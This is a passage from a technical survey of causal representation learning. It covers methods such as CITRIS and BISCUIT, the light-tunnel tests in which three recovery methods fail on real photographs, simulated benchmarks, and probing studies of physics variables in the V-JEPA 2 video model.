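More views can break a block into smaller ones. Yao and colleagues give an example with six variables and four views, which depend on variables {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, {1, 2, 3, 5, 6}, {1, 2, 3, 4, 6} and {1, 2, 4, 5, 6}. The first three views share variables 1, 2 and 3, and adding the fourth reduces the shared block to 1 and 2. Every view depends on both of these variables, so comparing what the views share cannot separate them.

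There are no interventions here, so the result is weaker. A variable can be shared between the two cameras without causing anything else in the scene. If the room lights flickered during filming, both cameras would record the flicker, and it would end up in the shared block with the arm.

### Time series with recorded interventions

CITRIS, a method by Lippe and colleagues, finds causal variables from video in which interventions occur. It requires a record of which variables were targeted at each time step, but not of the values they took. A log of a robot's actions could provide this record. The interventions don't have to cut a variable off from its causes, as long as they change how it behaves.

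The latent vector is larger than the system needs, and the network learns which of its numbers belong to which causal variable. Write zᵢ for the group of numbers assigned to variable i, and Iᵢ for the record of whether variable i was a target, 1 for yes and 0 for no. The network predicts the next latent vector as a product,

p(zᵗ⁺¹ | zᵗ, Iᵗ⁺¹) = Πᵢ p(zᵢᵗ⁺¹ | zᵗ, Iᵢᵗ⁺¹),

so each group may use the whole previous state but only its own intervention record. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) summarises the training objective as that of a variational autoencoder, which rewards accurate images and latent values that this prediction makes likely. If a group mixed two causal variables, it would need both records to predict itself well and would have only one. Numbers that belong to no causal variable go into a separate group.

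For any two variables, the theory requires that interventions target at least one of them at some point and do not always target both together. It also assumes that causes act only from one time step to the next. A low frame rate can break this assumption. If a tap on the pendulum comes between two widely spaced frames, the new velocity has already changed the angle by the next frame, so the tap looks like an intervention on both velocity and angle.

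Even then, CITRIS recovers only the part of a variable that the interventions affect. Lippe and colleagues call this part the minimal causal variable. They imagine a ball in one of two boxes, where each intervention moves it to the other box but keeps its position relative to the box. The method can identify which box the ball is in, but it can't assign the relative position to a causal variable, because no intervention changed that position. A minimal causal variable may have several dimensions, and the method doesn't determine the coordinates used to represent it. One version of CITRIS learns an invertible map from the latent vector of a pretrained autoencoder to the causal groups, so it could be useful for existing models such as those of Chen and colleagues.

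BISCUIT, which the same group published in 2023, drops the requirement to know the intervention targets. It assumes that a hidden yes-or-no variable determines whether an action affects a given causal variable. The researcher records only the action, such as where a robot arm reached, and the network learns the causal variables and the yes-or-no variable for each.

Each causal variable must respond to a different set of actions. If a drawer and a lamp respond to exactly the same actions, the method cannot separate them. There are 2ⁿ possible sets of n actions, so the number of different actions needed can grow much more slowly than the number of variables. The training objective resembles that of CITRIS but uses the learned switch instead of the recorded target.

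| Method | Extra data | Main assumptions | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive (Buchholz and colleagues) | A data set for an intervention on each variable, targets unknown | Linear causal links, Gaussian noise, interventions that cut a variable off from its causes | Order and scale of the variables |
| Multiview (Yao and colleagues) | Simultaneous views of each scene | Each view determines all the variables it depends on | Any smooth recoding within a shared block |
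| CITRIS (Lippe and colleagues) | A film with recorded intervention targets | No effects within a time step, targets that vary separately | Recoding within each variable, and any part the interventions never change |
| BISCUIT | A film with recorded actions | Two modes of behaviour per variable, with distinct switching patterns | Order and scale, where the scale may be nonlinear |

The choice of training task can matter as much as the constraint. Li, Sun and colleagues combined several causal constraints with reconstruction, contrastive and masked-prediction tasks on a simulated benchmark, and found that how well a constraint worked depended strongly on the task.

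### Grouping raw inputs by their effects

An older approach defines causal variables without assuming that the world contains a short list of them waiting behind the pixels. Causal feature learning, which Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt introduced in *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2015), starts with a raw input x and an effect t that someone has chosen to study. Two inputs belong to the same class if setting the input to one or the other leads to the same distribution of effects,

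P(t | do(x₁)) = P(t | do(x₂)),

where "do" marks an intervention. The causal variable is then simply the class to which an input belongs.

The corresponding observational classes are defined using P(t | x), the distribution of effects among cases where x happened to occur, instead of P(t | do(x)). For example, low barometer readings predict storms, so high and low readings fall into different observational classes. But turning the needle by hand does not change the weather, so all readings belong to a single causal class for storms.

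Chalupka and colleagues proved that, apart from coincidences with probability zero, each causal class consists of one or more whole observational classes. A researcher can therefore find the observational classes from existing records and then run one experiment per class, which takes far fewer experiments than testing every image. However, the causal classes depend on which effect is being studied. A variable that matters for storms may be irrelevant to crop yields, and the method would then sort the same inputs differently.

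*Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning on Microlevel Climate Data* (Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to maps of east–west wind and sea-surface temperature over the equatorial Pacific, treating wind as the input and temperature as the effect. The resulting classes included El Niño, when the eastern Pacific is unusually warm, and La Niña, when it is unusually cold, although the method received no information about when either had occurred. Clustering the temperature maps alone did not find these two classes, nor did clustering the wind and temperature maps together.

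Relating an input to its effect can reveal structure that similarity alone misses. But the study observed the winds without controlling them, and ocean temperature also influences the wind. The observational classes it found match what climate scientists already recognise, though it is not yet known which of them an intervention on the wind would merge.

### Orienting the arrows between known variables

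Two papers from October 2026 show what interventions contribute when the input is images. *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the causal arrows between variables. Its main example is a simulated scene with a pusher, four dominoes, a bell and a light. Labelled images specify what each latent number in the network should represent, so only the causal graph has to be discovered, not the variables.

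The program first uses a round of interventions to correct the network's readings of the images. It sets each variable to known values, compares them with the readings, and fits an increasing curve that converts the readings into the true values. It then freezes the curve and uses ordinary images to find which variables are directly linked. Correlations often can't show which way a link runs. In a chain of seven variables, for instance, they can't determine the direction of any of the six links.

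To find the directions, the program intervenes on the variable with the most undecided links. If setting domino 2 changes domino 3, but setting domino 3 doesn't change domino 2, the arrow runs from 2 to 3. In practice, the program compares how strongly each variable responds to the other and leaves the link undecided when the evidence is too weak.

To test the value of these interventions, Ding and colleagues added either 1,800 or 3,600 records to the same trained network with the same correction. The program recovered the true graph when the records came from interventions, but left six links without a direction when they were additional ordinary observations. Choosing the most informative target did not reduce the number of records needed compared with intervening on each variable in turn, so the gain here came from intervening, not from the choice of target. The comparison covers three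 random starts of one simulated domino task.

Elsewhere the graphs were less accurate. Across eight test settings, the full system had the fewest wrong links in six. It had none in a pick-and-place task and a domino task with simulated contact, but nine on a simulated spring. A rival method that learns from pairs of images taken before and after an intervention did better on a balance and on a set of gears. The training code and raw data are private, so the results are hard for others to check.

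A network can read variables more accurately and still be worse at predicting the effects of changing them. When Ding and colleagues retrained the readout and the decoder instead of fitting a correcting curve, the network's error in reading the variables was slightly lower, at 11.4 rather than 12.9 in their units. But its error in predicting how an intervention would change the other variables was about twice as large, at 10.0 rather than 5.0. The two set-ups differ in more than the correction, so the cause is uncertain.

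### Recovering a robot's joints as a block

In *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) study what remains identifiable under weaker assumptions about interventions than theory usually requires. Their interventions may change several variables at once, need not cut any causal links, and have unknown targets. Under these assumptions, they aim only to recover the "active block", the set of all variables that some intervention changes, separately from everything else in the image.

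For each intervention, the method calculates a gradient, which measures how the log odds that an image comes from the intervened set change with each latent variable. In the Gaussian example, the log odds were z₁ − ½, so the gradient is (1, 0) in the true variables and (0.71, −0.71) in the rotated ones. In the true variables, the gradient is zero for every variable that is neither a target of the intervention nor a direct cause of one. Training therefore searches for latent variables in which the gradients are zero outside a small block.

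The theorem requires two conditions on the interventions. Every direct cause of an active variable must also be active, or the gradients would have nonzero components outside the block. The gradients from the different interventions must also point in enough independent directions to span the block. Training then recovers the block up to a smooth invertible recoding, provided that the samples are independent, reconstruction is perfect and the number of underlying variables is known.

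Acartürk and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated robot arm with six varying joint angles, seen by two cameras. In the easier test, pairs of clean interventions changed one joint at a time, and the goal was to recover each joint's angle. The table converts their mean squared errors into degrees and compares them with the errors of RoboPEPP, a supervised network trained on labelled joint angles.

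| Joint | No labels in training | RoboPEPP, 1% labelled | RoboPEPP, 5% labelled | RoboPEPP, all labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5° | 21.1° | 15.7° | 3.1° |
| 2 | 7.0° | 11.3° | 7.5° | 1.8° |
| 3 | 26.7° | 27.9° | 21.0° | 4.8° |
| 4 | 10.7° | 13.2° | 8.9° | 3.1° |
| 5 | 25.5° | 28.8° | 22.4° | 5.7° |
| 6 | 16.2° | 25.6° | 16.3° | 6.0° |

Acartürk and colleagues call their results comparable to training with 5 per cent of the labels, or about 6,500 poses. This slightly overstates the results, since their errors are larger on four of the six joints. They also used 1,000 labelled poses after training to set the scale and zero point of each learned variable, close to the roughly 1,300 used for the 1 per cent column, though a straight-line fit would probably need far fewer. Even so, the method extracts individual joint angles from images without any labels during training. The impossibility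 results rule this out for images alone, but the interventions supplied the missing information.

The harder test used continuous video. A controller moved the arm towards goals that mostly required one joint to turn, but the other joints also moved a little, and successive frames were strongly correlated. Almost none of the theorem's conditions held. The latent vector had up to 32 numbers, and a designated block of them was meant to hold the information about the joints. With 32 numbers, this block explained 23 per cent of the variance in the joint angles without the constraint and 61 per cent with it.

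The unconstrained figure is a weak baseline, because that training does not distinguish the designated numbers from the rest. The compressed images the network started from explained 77 per cent, so the block lost some of the available information. The constraint also reduced the share explained by the full latent vector from 77 to 67 per cent. If every joint is a target, the block is the whole state of the arm, and recovering it up to a smooth recoding leaves the joints mixed, much as an ordinary autoencoder of the right size would.

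### What a film alone supports

Someone who can only film a system can still claim that a set of variables predicts the film, and can report properties that do not depend on the choice of variables, such as natural frequencies. With a second camera, they can also report which information the two views share.

Claims about particular variables must state their assumptions. "If the equations contain only sines and products, these are the variables" is a legitimate result, and other scientists can dispute the condition. Under some strong conditions, observation alone is enough. Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026) prove in *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* that when the hidden variables take only a few separate values and each measurement depends on only some of them, the data generally determine the variables up to their labels. This result might apply to a scene where each domino is either standing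 or fallen, but it does not apply to a pendulum's angle, which varies continuously. Their estimation procedure recovers the causal graph only up to Markov equivalence, so the direction of some arrows may remain unknown.

A film shows the order of events, and a domino that falls later cannot have toppled one that fell earlier. But order doesn't rule out a common cause. Two lamps on a timer may always light one after the other, and even a year of film would not show whether cutting the wire to the first would affect the second.

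An accidental change can sometimes serve as an experiment if the person filming knows what changed. Chen and colleagues replaced the air dancer's battery because its falling voltage would have added a variable. Recording at two fixed voltages, with everything else the same, would have given them an intervention on the fan. When a fire looks brighter partway through a YouTube video, viewers can't tell whether someone added wood, opened a vent or adjusted the camera. From that video, a researcher may claim to predict the flames, but not to know what would happen if someone closed the vent.

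## Testing causal recovery on a real optical experiment

Researchers had tested methods such as the contrastive method, the multiview method and CITRIS mostly on simulations built to satisfy the methods' assumptions. Gamella and colleagues tried these three on a real optical apparatus, where they set the causal variables themselves, and none achieved its goal. They then repeated the tests with simulated images and sensor readings, which gives some evidence about why each method failed.

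### The light tunnel

The apparatus is a causal chamber, a computer-controlled device that produces real measurements with a known causal structure. This chamber, called the light tunnel, has a lamp at one end and a camera that views the lamp through two linear polarizers in rotating frames. A linear polarizer passes only light that vibrates along one axis. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) lists 41 measured variables for the tunnel, and an experimenter can set 32 of them.

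Gamella and colleagues used five of them as the causes to recover: the brightness settings R, G and B of the lamp's red, green and blue LEDs, and the polarizer angles θ₁ and θ₂. The observations were the camera's images and, for the multiview method, readings from sensors that measure light intensity, the lamp's electric current and the two angles.

A program chooses the five settings before each photograph, so the researchers could impose whatever causal relations a method's theory requires. For the contrastive method, each setting was a weighted sum of its causes plus Gaussian noise. They took 10,000 photographs without intervention and 10,000 for each of five interventions, each of which shifted the average of one setting. The multiview method used the same 60,000 cases plus the sensor readings.

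CITRIS needs a sequence, so it received 100,000 successive steps. The brightness of the green light drifted towards that of the red, and the brightness of the blue towards that of the green. The second polarizer turned towards the first when blue was brighter than red, and away from it otherwise. At 70 per cent of the steps, the program also gave one randomly chosen setting a new value and recorded which setting it had changed.

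For the control condition, Gamella and colleagues replaced the tunnel with a deterministic simulator, so the same five settings always give the same image. The simulator calculates the sensor readings from physical formulas and draws the images with a small network trained on 108,900 other photographs. In the real tunnel, the lamp switches on and off 2,000 times a second, and the camera and sensors add noise. The polarizer angles affect how strong this noise is at the camera.

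### Why the angles are hard to recover

Two polarizers in a row dim light according to the angle between them. Malus's law gives the factor as cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) for ideal polarizers. Real ones absorb some light when their axes are parallel and leak a little when they are crossed, so the simulator's sensor model uses

(Tₚ − T꜀) cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) + T꜀

for each colour. Here Tₚ is the share of light that passes when the axes are parallel, and T꜀ the share that passes when they are at right angles.

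Polarizer angles of 0° and 30° give a cosine term of 0.75. Angles of 15° and 45° give the same value, because the formula depends only on the difference between the angles. Swapping the two polarizers' angles also leaves the term unchanged, because it only reverses the sign of that difference, which doesn't affect the cosine.

Brightness at the centre of the image does not even determine that difference. Treated as one uniform patch, the centre gives three numbers, one for each colour channel of the camera, but these depend on four unknowns: the three LED settings and the angle between the polarizers. Without the leak, for example, LEDs set to 200 behind polarizers 30° apart look the same as LEDs set to 150 behind aligned ones. The leak varies with colour and tints the image when the polarizers are nearly crossed, but the centre still gives only three numbers.

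The rest of the information must come from elsewhere in the image, most likely from a faint ring of reflections near the edge. The polarizer frames cause these reflections, which change as the frames turn.

The photographs contain enough information about the causes, however faint, for a network trained with labels to predict them well. Gamella and colleagues trained a small supervised network on 5,000 photographs labelled with the true settings and tested it on 500 others. Its predictions explained 97.6 per cent of the variance in the settings on the data for the contrastive and multiview methods, and 91.4 per cent on the data for CITRIS. If the first figure is an average over the five causes, the network must have explained at least 88 per cent of the variance in each. Gamella and colleagues warn against comparing these scores with those of methods that had no labels.

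### Scores for recovery

The mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, compares the true causes with the learned variables one by one. For d causes zⱼ and learned variables ẑⱼ, it is

MCC = max over π of (1/d) Σⱼ |corr(zⱼ, ẑ_π(j))|,

where π matches each cause with a different learned variable. The score is 1 when the method recovers every cause up to order, sign and scale.

The MCC can be fairly high even when the learned variables thoroughly mix the true causes. When the two independent Gaussian variables are rotated by 45 degrees, each learned variable is an equal blend of both causes, yet the MCC is 0.71.

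R² measures the share of a cause's variance that a predictor explains using the learned variables. It is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. If the predictor can use all the learned variables together, R² measures only whether they contain the information, so the rotated pair scores 1 even though it mixes the causes.

CITRIS assigns a group of latent numbers to each cause, so its R² scores form a table of groups against causes. The diagonal entries measure how well each group predicts its own cause and should be close to 1, while the off-diagonal entries measure how well it predicts the other causes and should be close to 0. Gamella and colleagues report the average of the diagonal entries and the largest off-diagonal entry.

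The structural Hamming distance is the number of differences between the true causal graph and the estimated one. A missing or extra arrow counts as one difference, and a reversed arrow counts as two.

### Results on photographs and simulated images

The table gives averages over five random starts, with standard deviations.

| Method and score | Perfect value | Real images | Simulated images |
|---|---|---|---|
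| Contrastive, MCC | 1 | 0.285 ± 0.054 | 0.891 ± 0.005 |
| Contrastive, structural Hamming distance | 0 | 7.6 ± 0.9 | 2.0 ± 0.0 |
| CITRIS, average diagonal R² | 1 | 0.092 ± 0.056 | 0.120 ± 0.068 |
| CITRIS, largest off-diagonal R² | 0 | 0.620 ± 0.091 | 0.636 ± 0.107 |

The contrastive method did fairly well on the simulated images and failed on the real ones, where each start produced a very different graph. The researchers kept as many arrows as the true graph has, a number that someone studying an unfamiliar system would not know. Because the totals match, each missing arrow comes with a false one. An average of 7.6 with this spread therefore means that four starts misplaced four arrows and one misplaced three. On the simulated images, every start misplaced one.

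The simulated score of 0.891 does not prove that the method separated the angles. The average would be the same if the method recovered the three colours perfectly but each angle with a correlation of only 0.73, which is close to the correlation for the fully mixed Gaussian pair.

CITRIS failed on both kinds of data, and its results differed less between them than between starts. The high off-diagonal value shows that some information about the causes was kept, but in the wrong group. But this value may depend heavily on details of the runs. A later search that included the main experiment's latent size, batch size and learning rate gave 0.207 instead of 0.620, with a diagonal average of 0.193, still far from 1.

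The multiview method had to find the causes that two views share. The image depends on all five causes, which are the red, green and blue LED settings and the two polarizer angles. The light and current sensors depend only on the LED settings, and each angle sensor depends only on its own polarizer. The method recovered the colours fairly well when it compared the image with the light and current sensors, but it did not recover the angles when it compared the image with the angle sensors. In one configuration from the later search, the R² scores were 0.80, 0.71 and 0.88 for red, green and blue, and only 0.30 and 0.48 for the two angles. Real and simulated data gave similar results.

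The angle scores are surprisingly low, given that each angle sensor's reading is almost linear in the angle. The score is an average over two encoders, one for the image and one for the sensor. If the sensor's encoder had preserved its input, the average would have been about 0.5 even if the image encoder had recovered nothing. Training therefore seems to have discarded information that the sensor supplied directly, possibly because the objective rewards agreement between the encoders and the image encoder had not found the angle.

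### Wrong assumptions or failed training

Each failure has two possible explanations. One is misspecification, where the method's assumptions about the mixing function are wrong for the tunnel, so even perfect training on unlimited data could lead to the wrong variables. The other is optimization failure, where the correct variables score best on the training objective but training never reaches them.

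The control suggests that the contrastive method is misspecified for the tunnel. Its implementation assumes that the causes determine the image exactly, which is true of the simulator but not of the tunnel. Buchholz and colleagues' theory can be extended to additive noise, but the tunnel's noise also depends on the settings. Gamella and colleagues suggest that noise makes it harder for the method to detect the interventions in the latent variables.

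However, the control changes more than the noise. The simulator also smooths out the frame reflections, and its images come from a small network, so they may be unusually easy for another network to decode. Averaging many photographs taken at the same settings would be a better control, because it would remove most of the noise and keep the reflections.

Another assumption, about the interventions, might also have failed. Each intervention shifted the average of one setting. If that setting still depended on its usual causes, the intervention changed only its noise, and interventions of that kind cannot identify the causal graph. But *CIDER-FM* (2026), which reuses the data set, describes the intervened settings as randomly assigned, which would make them independent of their usual causes. Either way, the interventions were the same for real and simulated images, so they cannot explain the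 gap between 0.891 and 0.285.

CITRIS seems to have failed because of an optimization problem. Removing the noise barely helped, and the theory behind CITRIS allows for noise. Gamella and colleagues also generated the sequence to fit the method's assumptions about time and interventions. They suspect that a failure in one of CITRIS's interacting parts, such as the encoder, spreads to the others, but they did not find the cause. They propose a simpler test with only the three colours.

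Gamella and colleagues also changed how the trained model is selected. Lippe and colleagues had chosen among trained CITRIS models partly by using a score that requires the true causes. Gamella and colleagues left this score out because nobody would know the true causes in a real application. Scores recorded during training show no sign that this hurt the result. They tested only the version of CITRIS that trains its own autoencoder, not the one that starts from a pretrained autoencoder.

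The evidence for an optimization failure is strongest for the multiview method. When the researchers trained the same image encoder with the true angles as labels, it recovered them with an R² of 0.993, and the encoders for the two angle sensors reached 0.998. The networks could therefore represent the angles, but they did not learn to do so when trained to produce matching outputs. The fault could lie in the training objective as implemented or in the search for its best value, and these results do not show which.

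Better settings alone seem unlikely to solve the problem. A search over 54 configurations of the contrastive method gave average scores between 0.18 and 0.36. The table labels these scores R², but they appear to be MCCs, judging by the value of 0.287 for the main experiment's configuration. Searches for the other two methods found no working configuration either. The search did not cover every choice that mattered, since the contrastive method also failed whenever the noise in the causes had a non-zero average.

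### What the test can establish

A program generated the causal relations among the five settings, so the tunnel can test assumptions about how causes produce images and readings. It can't test whether the relations among real causes are, for example, linear with Gaussian noise.

Gamella and colleagues add that a method that fails on such a simple system will probably fail on more complex ones, but success would not guarantee success elsewhere. A failure counts against the whole procedure, including the code and training settings, but does not disprove the identifiability theorem. To reduce the risk of their own errors, the researchers used the original implementations where possible, got help from the methods' authors and first ran the methods on data like those in the original papers. They favoured methods with available code, so their selection is not a representative sample of the field.

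The current version of the paper includes errata added after discussions with Francesco Locatello, who co-wrote both the impossibility proof and the multiview method. It still concludes that all three methods failed. The methods' authors seem to have made no other public response.

No later method appears to have recovered the five causes from the photographs without labels. Researchers still use the tunnel, but mostly for problems where they already know the variables. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) instead predicts the image from the five settings.

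Finding the causal arrows is difficult even when the variables are given. In *CausalArena* (2026), an established search method called GIES found 72 per cent of the tunnel's true arrows using data recorded with and without interventions, but only 42 per cent of the arrows it reported were correct. *EML-CD* (2026) uses a six-variable subset governed by Malus's law. The most accurate version of its method reported no false arrows but found only a third of the true ones.

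### Simulated benchmarks

Rendered scenes lack the tunnel's physical noise, but researchers can vary the scenes' causal structure much more freely. *CAUSAL3D* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) provides 19 data sets, each with 10,000 samples and two to five variables. Eight show physical systems such as springs, magnets and pendulums, and the other eleven follow invented rules, such as one linking a sphere's radius to a block's height.

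The benchmark gives no recovery score for representation learning. Instead, the researchers changed one learned variable at a time and inspected the decoded image. Making a block lighter reduced the deformation of the spring under it, but changing the deformation did not change the block's weight. This is the correct causal direction, but several of the methods started with part of the causal graph or labelled variables, so they may not have learned it from the images. Some decoded images were also distorted or showed changes beyond the intended property.

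Causal3D also includes a multiple-choice test in which general vision-language models predict what would happen after an intervention. Three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Haiku) scored between 97 and 100 per cent on reflections and lenses, but 50, 0 and 13 per cent respectively on magnetic fields. Liu, Qiao and colleagues found that the models relied mainly on prior knowledge and made little use of the images. These results are weak evidence about current models, which are several generations newer.

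*CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) does measure recovery. Its benchmark has 24 scenes of people in rooms, physical processes, robots and traffic, with about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos. The table averages the results over three still-image scenes. Its contrastive and multiview methods differ from those in the tunnel test.

| Method | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised network | 0.992 | 0.989 |
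| Sufficient Change | 0.577 | 0.913 |
| Contrastive Learning | 0.432 | 0.973 |
| Multiview | 0.400 | 0.845 |
| Mechanism Sparsity | 0.256 | 0.322 |

Contrastive Learning has an R² of 0.973 but an MCC of 0.432. Its latent vector contains nearly all the information about the causes, but the individual components mix the causes together. Chen, Deng and colleagues point out that the theory behind this method and the multiview one guarantees recovery only of blocks of variables, so a low MCC does not contradict it. On two video scenes, the best MCC among five methods designed for sequences was about 0.25.

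Because the benchmark comes with its simulator, researchers can restore a missing assumption and see whether recovery improves. Sufficient Change compares data collected under different conditions, and its theory requires more conditions than the standard scenes provide. When Chen, Deng and colleagues generated 40,040 new images of a cylinder on a spring under enough conditions, the method's MCC rose clearly. When they gave it wrong labels for the conditions, its R² fell to −6.8. Both results are evidence that misspecification affects recovery. However, CausalVerse's images have no sensor noise, so a method that is sensitive to noise could do well on the benchmark and still fail in the tunnel.

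In 2026, Li, Sun and colleagues compared training tasks on CausalVerse, a benchmark that several of them had helped to create. For images of a ball on a slope, replacing reconstruction with a contrastive task raised the MCC from 0.48 to 0.62. For videos of a robot with 57 changing variables, the same replacement raised it from 0.25 to 0.36, while reconstructing masked parts of the input lowered it to 0.08. The causal constraint stayed the same, so misspecified assumptions about the causes cannot explain these differences. The best image result is well below the 0.99 that a supervised network achieved on the same scene.

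## Decoding physical variables from video models

Chen and colleagues built a narrow layer into their network, so they knew where to look for the pendulum's state. Large video models have no such layer, and their developers train them only to predict missing or future parts of a video. If one of these models represents the speed of a ball, the information could be anywhere among thousands of activations. A probe can find this information, but finding it does not show that the model uses it.

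### How a probing study works

A researcher first renders clips in which an object's speed, direction and acceleration are known exactly. Each clip goes through the trained network, whose weights stay fixed, and the researcher records the activations h at every layer. For each layer, a separate probe learns to predict a chosen quantity y, usually with a linear formula,

ŷ = Wh + b,

where training sets the weights W and the offset b. The probe's R² on clips left out of its training measures how much of the variance in y can be read from that layer. Comparing layers shows where in the network the quantity becomes readable.

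The held-out clips must be separate from the training clips. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen in a Frame*, first split their data frame by frame, and their probe seemed to decode velocity with an R² of about 0.86. The score was spurious because nearly identical neighbouring frames appeared in both the training and held-out sets. They then kept all the frames from each episode in the same set.

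Several controls help in interpreting a good probe score. Shuffling the labels shows what the probe would score by chance. Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the network, with random weights, shows how much of the score comes from the input and the architecture, since random layers scramble an image without destroying the information in it. A probe on raw pixels serves a similar purpose. Another control is to check whether the probe could be predicting the variable from a different one that correlates with it. In one of the environments that Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested, the true position alone explained 7.7 per cent of the variance in velocity, so a probe could have scored that much without any information about motion.

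A powerful probe can mislead by doing the network's work for it. Suppose a layer contains only the ball's positions in two frames, (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂). The network has not computed the speed, but a probe with several layers can learn to compute

√((x₂ − x₁)² + (y₂ − y₁)²)/Δt

from these positions and will appear to find speed in the activations. A linear probe cannot take the square root, which is why researchers prefer it. But it can subtract, so it would still recover the velocity's horizontal and vertical components from a layer that holds only positions. Simple probes also err in the other direction, by missing a variable that the network encodes in a curved or scattered form.

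### Speed in the early layers, direction later

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) applied this method to two families of video encoders. They use "world model" to mean a learned system whose internal representations capture reusable structure of the environment and support prediction, imagination or planning.

Their main subject is V-JEPA 2, a model from Meta, which they tested in three sizes. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe how they trained it on more than a million hours of video. They cut each clip into small blocks of 16 × 16 pixels by two frames and hide some of them. An encoder E processes the visible part x, and a predictor P fills in the representation of the hidden blocks. Training minimises

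‖P(E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

over the hidden blocks, where y is the complete clip and Ē is a slowly updated copy of the encoder. The model therefore predicts representations and never has to draw pixels. The other family, VideoMAE-v2, reconstructs the hidden pixels themselves.

For their linear probes, Joseph and colleagues rendered clips of a single ball moving in a straight line, seen from above. The velocity set has 392 clips, covering eight directions, seven speeds from 1 to 7 metres per second and seven starting positions for each combination. The acceleration set has 280 clips, with the same directions and five accelerations from 2 to 10 metres per second squared. Each clip lasts 16 frames, or two-thirds of a second. The probes take activations averaged over the whole clip as input. For direction, they predict the sine and cosine of the angle, so that 359° and 1° count as close together.

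Probes could read speed and the size of the acceleration from the earliest layers, but they could read direction reliably only from about a third of the way through the network, at around layer 8 of 24 in the smallest V-JEPA 2. At the same depth, their accuracy at distinguishing possible from impossible events in IntPhys, a set of videos in which objects may vanish, change shape or jump, rose from about 50 per cent (chance) to between 85 and 95 per cent. Joseph and colleagues call this stage the Physics Emergence Zone. It appeared in all three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and in the largest VideoMAE-v2, but not reliably in the smaller VideoMAE-v2 models.

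Accuracy jumped similarly for detecting whether a video's frames had been shuffled, but not for counting objects or recognising the content of images, so the transition isn't just an effect of depth. The probes were most accurate in the middle third of the network and got worse towards the output, so probing only the final layer would have underestimated what the model encodes.

Layers before layer 8 already contain partial information about direction, each piece tied to one part of the picture, and a probe that pools the whole frame can combine these pieces with modest success. Between layers 7 and 8, individual patches abruptly begin to carry enough information for a probe to read the direction from one patch alone. A probe trained on one half of the frame works on the other half only after this stage, which suggests that the model now represents direction in a way that no longer depends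 on where the ball is.

The early availability of speed may require little learning. Every block in the input spans two frames, and a fast ball changes more pixels between them than a slow one, so a simple measure of change would predict speed fairly well. Testing an untrained copy of V-JEPA 2 would show how well speed can be decoded without training, but Joseph and colleagues do not report this test.

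They found acceleration readable as early as velocity and inferred that the network does not derive it from velocity. But every ball in the acceleration set starts from rest, so its average speed and the distance it covers in a given time are both proportional to its acceleration. A probe could therefore score perfectly on these clips by reading average speed and rescaling it. Clips with varied starting speeds would separate the two quantities.

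### Attention and separate subspaces

Joseph and colleagues also intervened on the network's attention, the mechanism by which each block draws information from other blocks. Some of the attention in the transition layers is unusually local. They disabled attention to nearby blocks in those layers and repeated the probes. They used ImageNet, a collection of labelled still images, as a control.

| Attention blocked within | Direction, R² | Possible or impossible, accuracy | ImageNet, accuracy |
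|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| 3 patches and 1 time step | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

Local attention clearly matters for both motion tasks and much less for still images, but the two tasks depend on it differently. When three time steps are blocked, accuracy at judging whether events are possible falls almost to chance, but direction can still be decoded fairly well. With the combined block, direction can no longer be decoded, but accuracy at judging whether events are possible stays above chance.

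The network also encodes direction and whether an event is possible in different parts of its activation space. At layer 8, probes find direction in a subspace with 136 of the 1,024 dimensions. This subspace captures 12.9 per cent of the one for possible and impossible events, close to the 13.3 per cent that a random subspace of the same size would capture. Joseph and colleagues conclude that, unlike a physics engine, the network does not reuse direction when judging events.

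This conclusion is stronger than the geometry supports. A program can compute kinetic energy from velocity and store the two values in separate places, so a lack of overlap does not rule out reuse. Testing for reuse would require changing the encoded direction and observing whether the judgement changes.

### One variable, many dimensions

Joseph and colleagues found that video models spread information about direction across many features rather than confining it to a single unit or axis. They trained a probe to read direction from the activations, removed the part it had used, and trained another on what was left, repeating this until the probes failed. This took roughly 40 to 50 features in the transition layers and up to 80 near the output. Individual neurons responded most strongly to particular directions, which together covered the full circle, but steering the activations within that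 circle alone barely changed the direction that a probe read.

For the main steering test, Joseph and colleagues trained 25 successive probes on 240 clips and an independent probe on the activations of 103 others. They then altered the activations of those 103 clips so that the steering probes would all read 90 degrees. Before the change, the independent probe's readings were on average 82.9 degrees from that target. Steering with one to five probes left the error above 50 degrees, and steering with 20 reduced it to 11.9. Each probe has a sine and a cosine output, so 20 probes amount to 40 dimensions. They also report an error below half a degree when steering along all the probe directions, but the 11.9 degrees come from the stricter test, in which the independent probe was not used for steering.

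The number of dimensions probably depends on the method as well as on the network. Suppose a network adds a variable s to one of two activations that share the same disturbance n:

h₁ = s + n,  h₂ = n.

If h₁ = s + n and h₂ = n, the best probe computes h₁ − h₂ and recovers s exactly. Removing that direction leaves s/2 + n in both activations, and a second probe can still estimate s from it. The procedure then counts two directions, even though the network encodes s in only one activation. Small samples add to the effect because many different weightings fit the data when there are 103 clips and 1,024 activations. Two probes for the same variable may therefore point in quite different directions, and steering along one will only partly change the other's output.

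Even allowing for this, the result is evidence against V-JEPA 2 having one unit per variable. The researchers found no single neuron or pair of axes that controls direction. Yet direction is still easy to decode, since the independent probe was off by only 4.9 degrees on unaltered clips. A variable can be decodable without having its own unit or pair of axes, and nothing in a video model's training rewards giving it one. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, got a short list of numbers because they forced the state through a layer that could hold only a few.

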